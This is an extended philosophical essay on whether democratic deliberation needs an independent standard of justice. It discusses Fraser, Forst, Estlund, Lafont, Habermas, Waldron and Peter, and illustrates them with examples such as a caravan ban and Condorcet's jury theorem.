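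Suppose a city employs home carers on low wages. Fraser would look for three kinds of obstacle. The carers may lack the money and free time to take part in the city's life, which calls for *redistribution*. Other residents may look down on caring as unskilled women's work, which calls for *recognition*. And many of the carers may be foreigners with no vote, which calls for *representation*.

Parity is a test of outcomes, so the city's pay scale is unjust if it leaves the carers unable to take part in social life as peers. Parity is also a condition of procedure, because a norm of justice is legitimate only if everyone concerned could agree to it as peers in fair and open deliberation. The city therefore needs fair deliberation to find out what parity requires, but, as Fraser puts it, "fair democratic deliberation presupposes that participatory parity already exists".

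Unlike the nobles in the previous section, who justified their privileges by their own agreement, Fraser does not need to justify parity by claiming that equal participants would vote for it. In her account, deliberation settles what parity requires in a given case, such as whether the carers need higher pay, shorter hours or the vote. In one passage that Simon Thompson discusses, she explicitly has philosophers work out which options are compatible with justice and citizens choose among them. He thinks this conflicts with her main argument, since citizens could then never reject parity itself. But it is hard to see how else parity could test outcomes, because if the city's residents could replace it with a principle that suited them better, the carers would have nothing left to appeal to.

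The circle also causes a practical problem. Calder (2011), in *Inclusion and Participation*, discusses what Kevin Olson calls the "paradox of enablement". The people who most need policies that promote parity are the least able to argue for them, because they do not yet have it. Calder concludes that no democratic procedure, however well designed, will solve this problem by itself, and that a society must address social and economic injustice first or at least at the same time.

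Calder also describes what can go wrong when governments act first. After 1997, the British government tried to reduce "social exclusion", partly by moving people from welfare into work. It treated participation as good for the people it meant to include and used economic pressure to make them participate, but gave them no say in the terms.

Fraser answers that deliberation only has to be *good enough*. It is good enough if its results reduce disparities, so that the next round is somewhat fairer and leads to better results again. The carers might win a small pay rise this year, which would let some of them give up a second job and come to next year's meetings.

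### Vicious circles and what to secure first

Simon Thompson accepts that justice and democracy depend on each other but points out, as Young had warned, that injustice can also weaken democracy, which then produces more injustice. If the carers lose this year's argument, they may have to work longer hours and miss next year's meeting.

He finds two ways out in Fraser's work and thinks neither is reliable. One is *reflexivity*, people's ability to step back from a practice and criticise it. A debate about wages can turn into a debate about who gets to take part in debates about wages. But this leaves the initiative with people who already have influence, and they need three things before they will act on it:

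- They need a motive. A party that benefits from the voting system has little reason to change it.
- They need to be able to see the problem. For most of the nineteenth century, most male citizens saw no good reason to give women the vote.
- They need the means, because a society may lack the institutions or resources to give everyone an effective voice.

The other solution is *counter-publics*, spaces where marginalised people describe what is happening to them in their own terms. Fraser's example is the feminist movement that introduced terms such as "date rape" and "sexual harassment". Simon Thompson replies that people without influence can criticise a decision freely and still fail to change it. Fraser partly agrees, saying that groups campaigning across national borders lack institutions that could turn their opinions into binding decisions.

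These criticisms show that escape is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. Women eventually got the vote, although the voters and legislators who had to agree were men. The argument about counter-publics mostly concerns foreigners who want a say in a state's decisions. It applies less well to Fraser's feminists, many of whom could vote, publish and sue.

Simon Thompson proposes giving justice more weight than democracy. He would make the conditions that fair and inclusive deliberation needs harder to change than anything else. A constitution could, for example, require a supermajority to change them. He would still let citizens change these conditions, because he thinks a norm of justice is legitimate only if the people bound by it can see themselves as its authors.

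He then has to say which conditions deserve this protection. If they are too weak, citizens can deliberate properly and still choose something plainly unjust. If they are too strong, they rule out reasonable views. Fraser's parity might rule out Rawls's *difference principle*, for instance, which allows inequalities if they benefit the worst-off group. Simon Thompson therefore suggests protecting a minimum along each of Fraser's three dimensions and leaving anything more ambitious to ordinary debate:

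| Dimension | Minimum to secure first | What citizens might aim for later |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | A minimum wage | A basic income at a suitably high level |
| Cultural standing | No contempt that seriously damages a group's chances in life | Values, built into institutions, that acknowledge every member |
| Political voice | Elected government and votes for all | Gender quotas and multicultural rights, for example |

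He offers these only as an indication. A minimum wage doesn't help people who can't find work, and the carers already have jobs but may still have no free evenings.

A supermajority rule also protects whatever is already in the constitution. Requiring two thirds of the votes to change the franchise would make it harder to take the vote away from anyone in a country where everyone has it, but where only men can vote, it would help the men who want to keep it that way. So the proposal may keep a fairly just society from entering a vicious circle, but it does little for a society already in one unless somebody first establishes the minimum by other means.

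The proposal also has trouble with the law on compulsory worship. Deliberation can go on without freedom of religion, so an ordinary majority could apparently abolish that freedom under Simon Thompson's scheme. He could answer that compulsory worship expresses the kind of contempt that damages a minority's chances in life, and perhaps it usually does. But a majority could impose its worship out of concern for other people's souls, without despising them or treating them worse in any other way, and the law would still be unjust.

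### Forst's single right

The German philosopher Rainer Forst thinks that the principles and the procedure rest on the same moral right. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), he argues that people have a right not to live under laws or institutions that nobody can adequately justify to them. Larmore's similar right concerned the political principles that states enforce, but Forst bases all of political and social justice on his, including human rights. He sees injustice as fundamentally arbitrary rule, and its primary victim as the person who does not count when others decide.

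An adequate justification must meet two criteria. *Reciprocity*, which Forst defines more narrowly than Gutmann and Thompson do, means that nobody may refuse others a claim they make for themselves, or assume that others share their values, interests or "higher truths". *Generality* means that everyone affected must be able to share the reasons for a basic norm. Reciprocity is enough to rule out the worship law. Its supporters claim the freedom to follow their own religion but deny it to others, and they justify this with a religious truth that the others reject.

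Each person can veto basic norms that fail these criteria, but not norms that they merely dislike. For example, a zealot who wants to suppress heresy cannot veto religious toleration, because he would be denying others a freedom that he claims for himself.

The same right requires a procedure that gives members of a society real power to demand reasons and to challenge the ones they get. Forst calls this *fundamental justice*. Members can then work towards *maximal justice*, in which they have fully justified their basic institutions to one another. This distinction resembles Simon Thompson's minimum and maximum, but Forst has a clearer reason for where the minimum lies. People are entitled to whatever they need to demand and contest justifications, whether or not that includes a minimum wage.

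Forst (2014), in *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, argues that even if a machine could distribute all goods correctly, this would not be justice, because people would only receive goods and have no part in deciding what they owe one another. The basic question, he writes, is "not what you have but how you are treated". For example, if a flood leaves one family poor and an exploitative employer leaves another equally poor, both need help, but only the second is a victim of injustice.

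### Whether the right is an independent standard

Forst openly calls his starting point a substantive moral right. He says that the foundation of his theory cannot be "constructed", meaning that no procedure of justification produces it. Philosophers can only uncover it by examining how people already justify themselves to one another. The right therefore does not depend on deliberation, whether actual or ideal. Forst also thinks that this right alone explains why human rights and democracy presuppose each other, whereas Habermas explained this by combining the discourse principle with the form of law.

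The right's requirements in particular cases are less clearly independent. For the worship law, Forst's standard seems to pass Estlund's test, because it stays the same without the deliberators. As with Cohen's argument for religious liberty, one person can apply it alone. The deliberators matter more for the carers' pay, because Forst thinks justified claims to goods do not exist until people have exchanged reasons about them. That is why he rejects the distribution machine. He seems to judge some serious wrongs by a standard one person could apply, and to leave much of the rest to a procedure.

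Forst might reject this division, because he insists that every norm people use to criticise a practice must itself survive discussion. Someone who condemns the worship law has to defend that verdict to the majority. If the majority listens and remains unconvinced, Forst does not conclude that the verdict was wrong, because his criteria are meant to separate better reasons from worse ones when people disagree. So the law is unjust because its supporters have no adequate reason for it, whether or not they admit this. That is a standard for outcomes, but unlike the utilitarian's, it refers to what people can justify to one another.

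The right itself still needs a defence. Forst agrees that analysing the rules of argument is not enough, and that a philosopher also has to explain why people have a duty to justify themselves. He argues that people who protest against injustice have always been demanding reasons from those with power over them. This is good evidence that the idea is not just a philosopher's invention, but it would not persuade a ruler who understands the demand and sees no reason to meet it.

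The difference between a right like this and a revisable principle matters most when nobody objects. Suppose all the citizens of a country, after long and fair discussion, vote to let one family rule without giving reasons. Under Simon Thompson's scheme, a vote that large could repeal the conditions of deliberation. Gutmann and Thompson could call the vote a mistake only by appealing to reciprocity, which these citizens have just given up. Forst can say that the family still owes its subjects reasons, because the right to justification is irrevocable and never came from a vote. His answer seems the best of the three, especially because the citizens' children will have to live under the family's rule without having voted for it.

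## The case for judging outcomes by an independent standard

Forst, Gutmann and Dennis Thompson all take as fixed something that deliberation does not create, mainly the idea that people owe one another reasons. Other philosophers think the results of deliberation, such as a pension law or a rule about dismissals, can also be right or wrong by a standard that is independent of the discussion and of anyone's agreement.

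### Why not flip a coin?

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues against valuing democracy only because it is fair. Suppose a vote between two pension laws mattered only because it gave every adult an equal chance to influence the result. A coin toss would also give everyone an equal chance, because nobody could influence it, and it would save the cost of campaigns and polling stations. Yet hardly anyone would want to make laws this way, and Estlund thinks a coin toss could not justify forcing people to obey to the same extent as a vote. He explains that we expect people's opinions to contain some intelligence, perhaps only enough to do better than chance. That expectation makes sense only if one law can be better than the other regardless of how people vote.

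Estlund assumes very little about what "right" means here. He needs moral truth only in the sense that anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust also thinks it is true that sex discrimination is unjust.

Perhaps citizens prefer votes to coin flips just because they want to get what they want. Six friends choosing a film might prefer a vote because it will probably please more of them, even though no film is the correct one. But the friends are still judging the two procedures by their results, and their standard, that more people enjoy the evening, can be defined without reference to voting.

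A better objection is that holding a vote, unlike tossing a coin, treats people's opinions as worth hearing, whatever the outcome. But a country could debate its pension laws for a year, give everyone a hearing, and then toss a coin. If that still seems wrong, it is presumably because the arguments made no difference to the result. It is hard to see why they should make a difference unless better arguments tend to lead to better laws. Peter, who thinks political legitimacy needs no independent standard, would disagree.

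Even if the coin-flip argument succeeds, it supports only a standard independent of *actual* deliberation. Habermas could say that a real debate is better than a coin flip because it is more likely to arrive at the law that ideal deliberation would choose. Showing that ideal deliberation could also go wrong requires examining what its participants are trying to do.

### What people in a discussion are looking for

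Suppose people under ideal conditions are discussing a rule that lets employers dismiss women who become pregnant. One participant objects that a woman would lose her income just when she most needs it. Another defends the rule because small firms can't afford to keep a job open. "The rule is unjust because we would all agree that it is" gives no such reason to someone who is still making up her mind. If the loss of income convinces people, it is natural to think that it also makes the rule unjust, and that the rule would have been unjust even if they had never met.

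In his 1993 article, Estlund supports this argument by distinguishing *performative* from *cognitive* judgments. A judge who fines a driver makes a performative judgment, which makes the driver owe the money and is neither true nor false. A juror who judges that the driver went through a red light makes a cognitive judgment, which may be mistaken. The judgments that deliberative democrats want voters to pool are cognitive, so they need a standard by which the voters could be wrong.

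Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, similarly holds that participants have to assume that many of their decisions are correct or incorrect whether or not they actually consent to them. Habermas could accept this too, since it concerns only actual consent. He could also have the participants ask only whether each of them can *accept* the rule, but they would still need reasons for accepting or refusing it. If each of them considers only their own gain, they are bargaining. If they consider whether the rule serves everyone's interests equally, that seems to be true or false of the rule before they agree.

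### Lafont's criticism of Habermas

Lafont (2002), in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, argues that discourse ethics needs a substantive idea of justice. She thinks Habermas already has one, namely that a norm is just if and only if it is equally in everyone's interest. Without this idea, participants would not know what they were looking for. But Habermas also holds that a norm's rightness consists in its acceptability under ideal conditions, and Lafont thinks he cannot hold both views.

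People in ideal deliberation might agree to a norm *because* it is equally in everyone's interest, in which case the norm is already just and their agreement is only a sign of this. Or a norm might count as equally in everyone's interest because they would agree to it. Lafont calls this second view decisionism, since it makes justice a matter of what people decide. She cites the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who argued that such an agreement is an act of collective will, and that the only remaining question is who gets to take part. Habermas rejects this because he thinks moral questions have answers that people can know. According to Braga's *Habermas e a questão do realismo moral* (2011), Lafont challenges, in a later article, Habermas's thesis that justice is a purely epistemic concept, meaning one that reduces a norm's validity to its acceptability.

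Lafont's argument is easiest to follow in a case of honest mistake. Suppose a town requires builders to put asbestos in its schools to protect children from fire. Everyone affected discusses the rule on equal terms and considers all the available evidence, but nobody knows yet that the dust causes cancer. When people find out, they say that the rule was never in the children's interest and that they were wrong to think it was.

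Habermas says a norm that passes his test U is valid relative to a time and a state of knowledge. Lafont thinks this explains well when people are justified in calling a norm just. But she points out that we do not say a norm was just last year and is unjust now, so a norm's being just must involve more than people being justified in calling it just.

Habermas could idealise further and imagine discussants who know every consequence and everybody's true interests. Lafont replies that the theory would then be true but uninformative, because a norm would be just if people who could not be wrong about justice would agree to it. We need discussion because we are fallible, and such people would have no need to hear objections or convince anyone.

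Lafont thinks norms are just or unjust depending on how they affect the interests that all human beings share and cannot rationally give up, because people need these interests to go on living as rational beings. She doesn't think this commits her to believing in mysterious moral objects. Someone who denies that there are facts about justice also believes that people have interests, and disagrees with her only about whether everyone shares any of them. She accepts that if nobody shared any, it would make no sense to call a norm just or unjust.

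Her standard works best for serious wrongs. Two pension laws might both give people everything they cannot do without but divide the rest of the money very differently. Both would then seem just by her standard, and citizens would need some other way to choose between them.

### The best reply for Habermas

Habermas answered Lafont in "Rightness versus Truth", a chapter of *Truth and Justification*. López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, defends him by arguing that whenever a real agreement seems unjust to us, we can criticise the way people reached it. For example, Spanish opponents of the Enlightenment cheered King Ferdinand VII with "Long live our chains!" A critic can object to their consent without a theory of human interests, by pointing out that they lacked the education and freedom of speech to form their opinion freely. López de Lizaga thinks that if people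 agree on sufficiently equal terms and the result still seems unacceptable, someone's voice must have been missing, perhaps the critic's own.

He also thinks it is dangerous to criticise an agreement without identifying a condition of fair discussion that it violated. Many people have found it intuitively obvious that couples of different races, or of the same sex, should not live together. If critics have to name the violated condition, they can still complain on behalf of the oppressed, but people who object to these couples have no violation to name.

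López de Lizaga adds that Lafont misdescribes what participants are doing. People who argue about water or wages are trying to reconcile conflicting interests and do not see themselves as researchers looking for a common interest that already exists. Habermas likewise says that equal consideration of interests comes at the end of the discussion, not the beginning. Lafont also has to explain how people could know what is just before they discuss it. López de Lizaga thinks Rawls's example of a criminal trial hides this difficulty, because a trial mainly establishes facts about the past.

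He says that believing in an independent standard doesn't help anyone foresee consequences they would otherwise miss. That is true, but Lafont's point was about what it means to have been wrong, and in the asbestos case the townspeople were wrong although nobody was missing from the discussion. Looking for a missing voice also requires another test if we infer that someone was missing *because* the result is unacceptable, since we must already have judged the result. The method works only where we can find the fault independently, as we can with Ferdinand's supporters.

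López de Lizaga concedes that Lafont's argument is strongest on the difference between a reasoned agreement and a compromise. Suppose two sisters divide an orchard equally because a lawsuit would ruin them both, and two brothers divide theirs equally because each planted half the trees. Nobody uses force, and the results are the same. Habermas would say that the brothers have the right sort of reason for agreeing. Lafont can ask what makes it the right sort, and the obvious answer is that it shows the division is equally in both brothers' interest. López de Lizaga thinks a proceduralist can draw the distinction too.

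Habermas thinks that moral insight combines discovery with construction, because agreement makes "a constructive contribution" to a norm's validity. He still calls rightness analogous to truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him objects that he never explains the basis for the analogy. Lafont therefore seems to have the better argument about serious wrongs. Habermas's view is more plausible where people need to talk to find out what their interests are.

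### Why a wrong decision can still bind

If political questions have right answers, some people probably know them better than others. Estlund believes there are right answers but rejects *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. He argues that knowing what to do does not give anyone the right to decide: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a dying patient, but doctors are allowed to treat us mainly because we consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

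So something else has to justify making people obey. Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. If it had to be acceptable to everyone, a Nazi could block any law that protected Jews. Estlund disqualifies the view that one race should rule others, for example, and gives no weight to objections that depend on it. A qualified view may still be false. Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that anyone may force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. And even if some people know best how to run a country, others can doubt this without being vicious or irrational.

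Estlund's alternative, *epistemic proceduralism*, holds that democratic laws have authority because democracy is better than chance at finding right answers, and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified views. The right answers don't depend on the procedure, and the theory doesn't specify what they are.

Estlund's model is the jury trial. If a jury hears all the evidence and acquits a guilty man, his neighbours may not lock him up themselves. If the jury convicts an innocent woman, the jailer may not release her just because he disagrees with the verdict. Within limits, then, a verdict binds people even when it is wrong. But it would have little authority if the court had decided by rolling dice, so its authority depends partly on trials tending to convict only the guilty. In the same way, a citizen who thinks a new tax unjust may have to pay it because of how parliament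 passed it. She can still think it unjust, because the vote gives her no strong reason to change her mind.

This explains why the procedure matters, but not why anyone has a duty to obey it. Estlund bases that duty on what he calls *normative consent*, by which you are bound as if you had consented to an authority if it would have been wrong for you to refuse. His reason is that you can't escape a duty by refusing wrongly. If people without courts devised a jury system, Estlund thinks it would be wrong for any of them to reject its authority, and he thinks the same of democracy. The principle is controversial because it doesn't hold for consent in general. Even if a patient is wrong to refuse an operation, the surgeon may not operate. Estlund accepts that invasive acts are different and defends the principle only for authority.

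Lafont agrees that experts have no right to rule but thinks Estlund gives the wrong reason. Estlund argued in an earlier paper that no expert could be recognised as one by all reasonable people. Lafont asks why that should be required, since other physicists, not the public, judge who is a good physicist. The requirement makes sense only if experts need permission from the people they want to rule, and in that case they need it even if everyone agrees that they know best. Even if a patient is certain that her surgeon knows best, only she can consent to the operation, because she is the one taking the risk.

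This criticism also applies to Estlund's 2009 version, which says the trouble with rule by experts is what people believe about the experts, and not exactly the lack of consent. Lafont herself keeps two requirements apart. A law should be just, and the people who must obey it should be able to accept the reasons for it, whether or not this makes the law more just.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Epistemic proceduralism holds only if democracy is better than chance at finding right answers. The most famous argument that it is comes from the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, that everyone votes for the option they believe is correct, and that the votes are statistically independent. Under these assumptions,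 the probability that the majority is right rises towards 100 per cent as the number of voters grows.

With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the expected number of correct votes is 5,100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from this, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 50. A majority needs 5,001 votes, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number, so the majority is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives 99.97 per cent for the same case, but each voter would have to be right about 51.7 per cent of the time to produce that figure.) If each voter is slightly worse than chance, the same mathematics makes a large majority almost always wrong:

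| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| 1,001 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | 2.2% |

So much depends on whether voters are more or less than 50 per cent likely to be right, and the theorem does not establish which. Many voters do not know basic facts about politics. Estlund replies that parents also do badly when pollsters ask them about raising healthy children, but this doesn't mean they make bad decisions.

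Critics mostly attack the theorem's assumptions. One objection is that people influence one another, so their votes are not independent. If 10,100 voters fall into 101 equal groups, and everyone in each group copies that group's own commentator, there are only 101 independent opinions. If each commentator is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 58 per cent of the time.

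Another criticism is that information is unevenly spread between classes, regions and religions. Suppose 4,000 voters know an important fact and are each right 55 per cent of the time, while 6,000 do not know it and are each right 45 per cent of the time. The majority of all 10,000 is then right only about 2 per cent of the time, although a majority of the 4,000 voting alone would almost always be right. Critics also object that voters' ideological biases make them poor independent observers of the common good.

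Supporters have extended the theorem to choices between more than two options and developed versions with weaker assumptions. Estlund thinks the obstacles to applying it to democracy are fatal. The argument is awkward for deliberative democrats in any case, because discussion may make each voter more likely to be right but also makes votes less independent. Rousseau, whom philosophers often treat as a forerunner of this argument, expected good decisions from well-informed citizens who did not communicate with one another.

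### Landemore on diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her case for democracy less on the number of citizens than on how differently they think. She uses a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to the theorem, a random group drawn from a large set of problem-solvers of limited ability typically does better than a group of the best individuals from the same set, because the best individuals may think alike. Five leading traffic engineers who trained together may all get stuck at the same point, whereas a mixed group may include a bus driver who sees a way past it, and the others can build on her idea. Landemore concludes that we can expect democracy to make better decisions than experts. Her argument suits deliberation better than Condorcet's does, since people combine their ideas by talking.

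Critics dispute both the theorem and Landemore's use of it. The encyclopedia lists Quirk, Brennan, Abigail Thompson and Bajaj among them. One objection is that the members of Hong and Page's groups all agree on what counts as a better solution, whereas the bus driver and a shopkeeper may disagree about whether lighter traffic is worth higher parking charges. A varied group can also share a mistake, in which case no member will correct it.

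Estlund does not need to show that democracy outperforms experts, so more modest arguments may be enough for him. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts who know how to solve problems need ordinary people to tell them where the problems are. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He argued that this is because politicians who face elections and newspapers have reason to respond to the needs of the poor. His evidence therefore supports voting and publicity more than it supports deliberation.

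Estlund's theory requires that people be able to recognise, from every qualified point of view, that democracy tends to decide well. Famine is a useful case for him because people with very different ideas of justice can all see that preventing it is better than letting it happen. It is much less clear how they could all recognise that democracy tends to decide well about inheritance tax, because they disagree about what a good decision would be.

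## The case against any independent standard in politics

Estlund wants democracy to do better than chance at finding right answers, although people disagree about what those are. Other philosophers take this disagreement as a reason to leave right answers out of political theory. Some deny that an independent standard exists, some think that nobody can know what it requires, and some say only that nobody may use it to overrule citizens.

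Suppose a parliament bans living in caravans. The ban mostly affects a travelling people who make up one per cent of the population. Travellers can vote and stand for office, they spoke at every hearing, and members of parliament spent a year considering the testimony. Most members sincerely believe that children need a fixed home and a single school, and they pass the ban by 180 votes to 120. The travellers can campaign to repeal it, but until they succeed they have to give up their way of life.

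### Existence, knowledge and authority

If no independent standard exists, the members could not have decided wrongly as long as they followed a fair procedure. If a standard exists but nobody can know what it requires, the ban may be unjust, but nobody can justifiably say so. Someone who objects only to overruling citizens can be certain that the ban is unjust and still think a court should let it stand.

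Few philosophers outright defend the claim that political decisions answer to no independent standard, which Estlund calls nihilism. In a passage quoted by Trejo Mathys, Estlund finds it odd that deliberative democrats care so much about public discussion of a decision's merits yet never grant that there is any standard of merit apart from the procedure. Trejo Mathys replies that Estlund quotes Habermas misleadingly here. Habermas is also a poor example of a nihilist because he thinks any real parliament can fail the test of ideal deliberation.

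The legal theorist Hutchinson (2008) comes closer to the second claim in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*. He doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for reaching correct decisions about rights. He argues that without such grounds, claims about which institution gets better results rest on claims about which institution ought to decide.

Neither claim does much to protect voters from being overruled. If there are no facts about justice, a court that strikes down the ban does the voters no injustice. If nobody can know what rights people have, nobody can know that they have a right to an equal vote. So anyone who thinks judges *wrong* citizens by overruling them must claim to know at least one requirement of justice.

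### Waldron on disagreement about justice

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the claim about authority. He thinks that people have rights, and that an elected legislature should have the final say on what those rights are. His argument in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) is roughly this:

1. People need common laws, but they disagree about which laws to have.
2. They disagree about justice and rights just as sincerely. One member of parliament thinks the caravan ban violates a family's right to live as it chooses, while another thinks it protects a child's right to an education.
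3. So it doesn't help to tell them to follow the correct standard of justice. Somebody has to decide which standard that is, and they need a procedure for deciding.
4. The procedure should show equal respect for everyone who disagrees. Majority decision does this, because it counts each person's view and counts them all equally.

Step 3 does not depend on moral scepticism. One of the two members may be right about the ban, but she has no agreed method for proving it to the other.

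Step 4 needs more support, because other procedures also treat people equally, such as drawing one voter's name from a hat and adopting that person's view. Waldron suggests that majority rule is better because it gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome. Estlund (2000) confirms this claim in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*. With three voters, a person's vote decides the matter if the other two split. If each of those two is equally likely to vote either way, they split in two of the four possible cases, so the chance is 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the lottery. In general, for an odd number of voters *n*, the chance under majority rule is the number of ways to divide the other *n* − 1 voters into equal halves, divided by 2 to the power *n* − 1. The lottery gives 1/*n*.

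| Number of voters | Chance of deciding the outcome, majority rule | Chance of deciding the outcome, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27.3% | 11.1% |
| 101 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,001 | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Estlund doubts that the difference matters. He argues that a coin toss treats everyone alike without giving anyone a chance to decide the outcome, so equal respect alone doesn't explain why a larger chance of deciding it is better. If a larger chance were the aim, a legislature of nine would be better than one of 101, yet Waldron admires large, varied assemblies that deliberate intelligently. Estlund points out that size, variety and intelligent deliberation don't make a procedure fairer, though all of them could make a wise decision more likely.

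Estlund also argues that Waldron's premises undermine his conclusion. Waldron holds that political authority must be justifiable to each person it binds, apart from people whose objections are crazy or vicious. He also seems to hold that reasonable people can reject any view about what justice or fairness requires. But then they can reject majority rule. For example, a traveller might object that travellers should decide questions about how travellers live, which is neither crazy nor vicious. If her objection counts, parliament has no authority over her, and by the same reasoning no government has authority over anyone.

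In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, Waldron proposed that a law must be justifiable to a person before she has a duty to obey it, but not before the state may force her to. Estlund answers that the state could then have enforced the best laws from the start without a vote. He recommends that Waldron instead treat some sincere and decent objections to majority rule as unreasonable. That would preserve parliament's authority, but one principle about how to treat people would then hold whether or not everybody accepted it. Disagreement alone would no longer be a reason to reject other such principles, like a right to choose one's own way of life.

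Waldron also asks how anyone could trust a procedure to find just laws without already knowing which laws are just. Estlund thinks this is the normal situation in science, where researchers can't look up the answers to check a method, so they have to argue that it tends to find the truth, whatever the truth is. But researchers can at least test a method on questions whose answers they know by other means, whereas people who disagree about justice may not agree on enough test cases. Estlund admits that he can't guarantee an argument that every reasonable person would accept.

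### Saffon and Urbinati on equal liberty

In *Procedural Democracy, the Bulwark of Equal Liberty* (2013), the political theorists María Paula Saffon and Nadia Urbinati base their defence of majority rule more on equal freedom than on disagreement. They argue that democratic procedures are valuable because they let people who disagree live under common laws and remain equally free. Everyone has an equal vote and may speak, organise and stand for office. People who lose a vote keep these freedoms and can try to win the next one.

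On this view, the vote on caravans had no independently correct answer, so the travellers who lost were not mistaken. Saffon and Urbinati object to theories like Estlund's because such theories make the value of democracy depend partly on its results. If democracy were valuable for finding right answers, a country whose voters often chose badly would have a reason to give some of them less power. Estlund avoids this conclusion by denying that knowing best gives anyone a right to rule. Saffon and Urbinati explain more simply that even a foolish voter keeps her vote because she is as free as anyone else.

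### Peter on learning without a right answer

Someone who accepts all this could still value deliberation for what people learn from it, as well as for its fairness. Theorists who do so usually hold that there is a correct decision to learn about. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, tries to preserve the role of learning without relying on a correct decision. She holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if it results from a process that is both politically and epistemically fair. Epistemic fairness concerns how people form beliefs together, including whether they take each other's views seriously as possible sources of knowledge.

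Peter argues first against people who value democracy only for its results. They need an ideal outcome, such as an equal distribution of income, to measure results against, but reasonable people disagree about which outcome is ideal. Following Amartya Sen, Peter says that people set their own goals as well as receive well-being, and that respecting them means letting them help judge what their society should aim at. A government that gave the travellers excellent houses without asking whether they wanted houses would fail to respect them.

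She also argues that discussion helps to create the options. Sen observed that people need public discussion even to understand their own needs. At the hearings, members of parliament might learn that travelling children change schools so often because councils keep closing caravan sites. A law to keep the sites open, which nobody had proposed before, would then become a serious alternative to the ban.

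Estlund's theory can explain this too, because discussion that turns up better options makes a correct decision more likely. Peter objects that Estlund has trouble explaining the value of disagreement that persists. If there is one correct answer and the majority has found it, those who still disagree are wrong. She thinks their continued criticism may be valuable because it clarifies problems that people do not yet understand well.

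That reason seems to reintroduce a correct answer, because people who understand a problem badly are missing something about it, and it is hard to see what that could be if there is nothing to get right. Peter could reply that they are missing facts, for instance about school closures, and that facts have nothing to do with a standard of justice. That is a fair reply for some of what people learn, but members who come to see that they had been treating the travellers' attachment to their way of life as a whim have learned something about how much it should count. Peter would have to say that this change is an improvement only because it came from a fair exchange, while the members themselves would probably say that they had been wrong.

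Peter's theory is also only about legitimacy, so a person could accept the whole of it and still call a legitimate law unjust.

### Whether a standard of justice is anti-democratic

Others besides Habermas have objected that Rawls settles principles of justice before any citizen votes. The philosopher Paul Weithman finds that much of the literature on deliberative democracy makes a criticism of this kind, that independent standards are anti-democratic, and he defends Rawls against it. In *Democracy and justice*, a comment on Weithman, Estlund agrees that Rawls's theory escapes the charge, "but not for Weithman's reasons". Rawls is also unlikely to have opposed deliberation, since he implied that a well-ordered society would be a deliberative democracy, as Weithman (2025) points out in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*.

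Estlund's discussion of Waldron suggests a better defence, which is that a standard can exist without anyone having the authority to apply it. A traveller can call a law unjust, whatever parliament thinks, without claiming any right to rule the country. Even if there were a standard that no reasonable person could object to, people could still reasonably doubt that a court would apply it better than an elected majority. Estlund also agrees with Waldron that a right's importance does not by itself justify an institution that can overrule voters to protect it, because people also have a right to govern themselves.

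The complaint against Rawls conflates two meanings of "constrain". A promise constrains me because breaking it would be wrong, even if nobody may force me to keep it. A locked door constrains me by physically stopping me from leaving, whether or not I ought to leave. Principles of justice constrain voters as a promise does. Someone who wants judges to enforce those principles also wants the second kind of constraint, and needs a further argument for it.

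### Courts that apply a standard

Judicial review of legislation gives courts some power to test laws against individual rights. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) describes how this power varies by country. In the United States, judges can refuse to apply a law that violates constitutional rights, which in effect ends it. Canadian judges can too, unless the legislature declares that the law applies notwithstanding those rights, which it rarely does. British judges can only declare a law incompatible with protected rights. The law remains in force, though a minister may then use a faster procedure to amend it. New Zealand's judges must also apply the law, but they look for an interpretation that avoids the violation.

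A British judge could therefore declare that the caravan ban violates the travellers' rights, but the ban would stand until elected politicians changed it. The judge would be applying a standard publicly and officially without the authority to impose it.

Waldron opposes only the strong form of review, in which judges can set a law aside. He argues that it shouldn't be expected to protect rights better than a legislature would, because judges get distracted by precedents and by the wording of old texts. In the 1960s, the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment, all after serious debate and without a court forcing it to. American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. But they also ruled against racial segregation in schools, and in 2003 a Massachusetts court ruled that the state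 could not limit marriage to a man and a woman. Waldron concludes that comparing results is inconclusive.

Waldron thinks legislatures clearly have a fairer procedure than courts for settling disagreements about rights. Judges disagree about rights just as citizens do, and then they vote, so strong judicial review replaces a majority of the people's representatives with a majority of a few unelected judges. *Law and Disagreement* had already argued that any standard needs a procedure, and judicial review is a procedure that gives most citizens no say.

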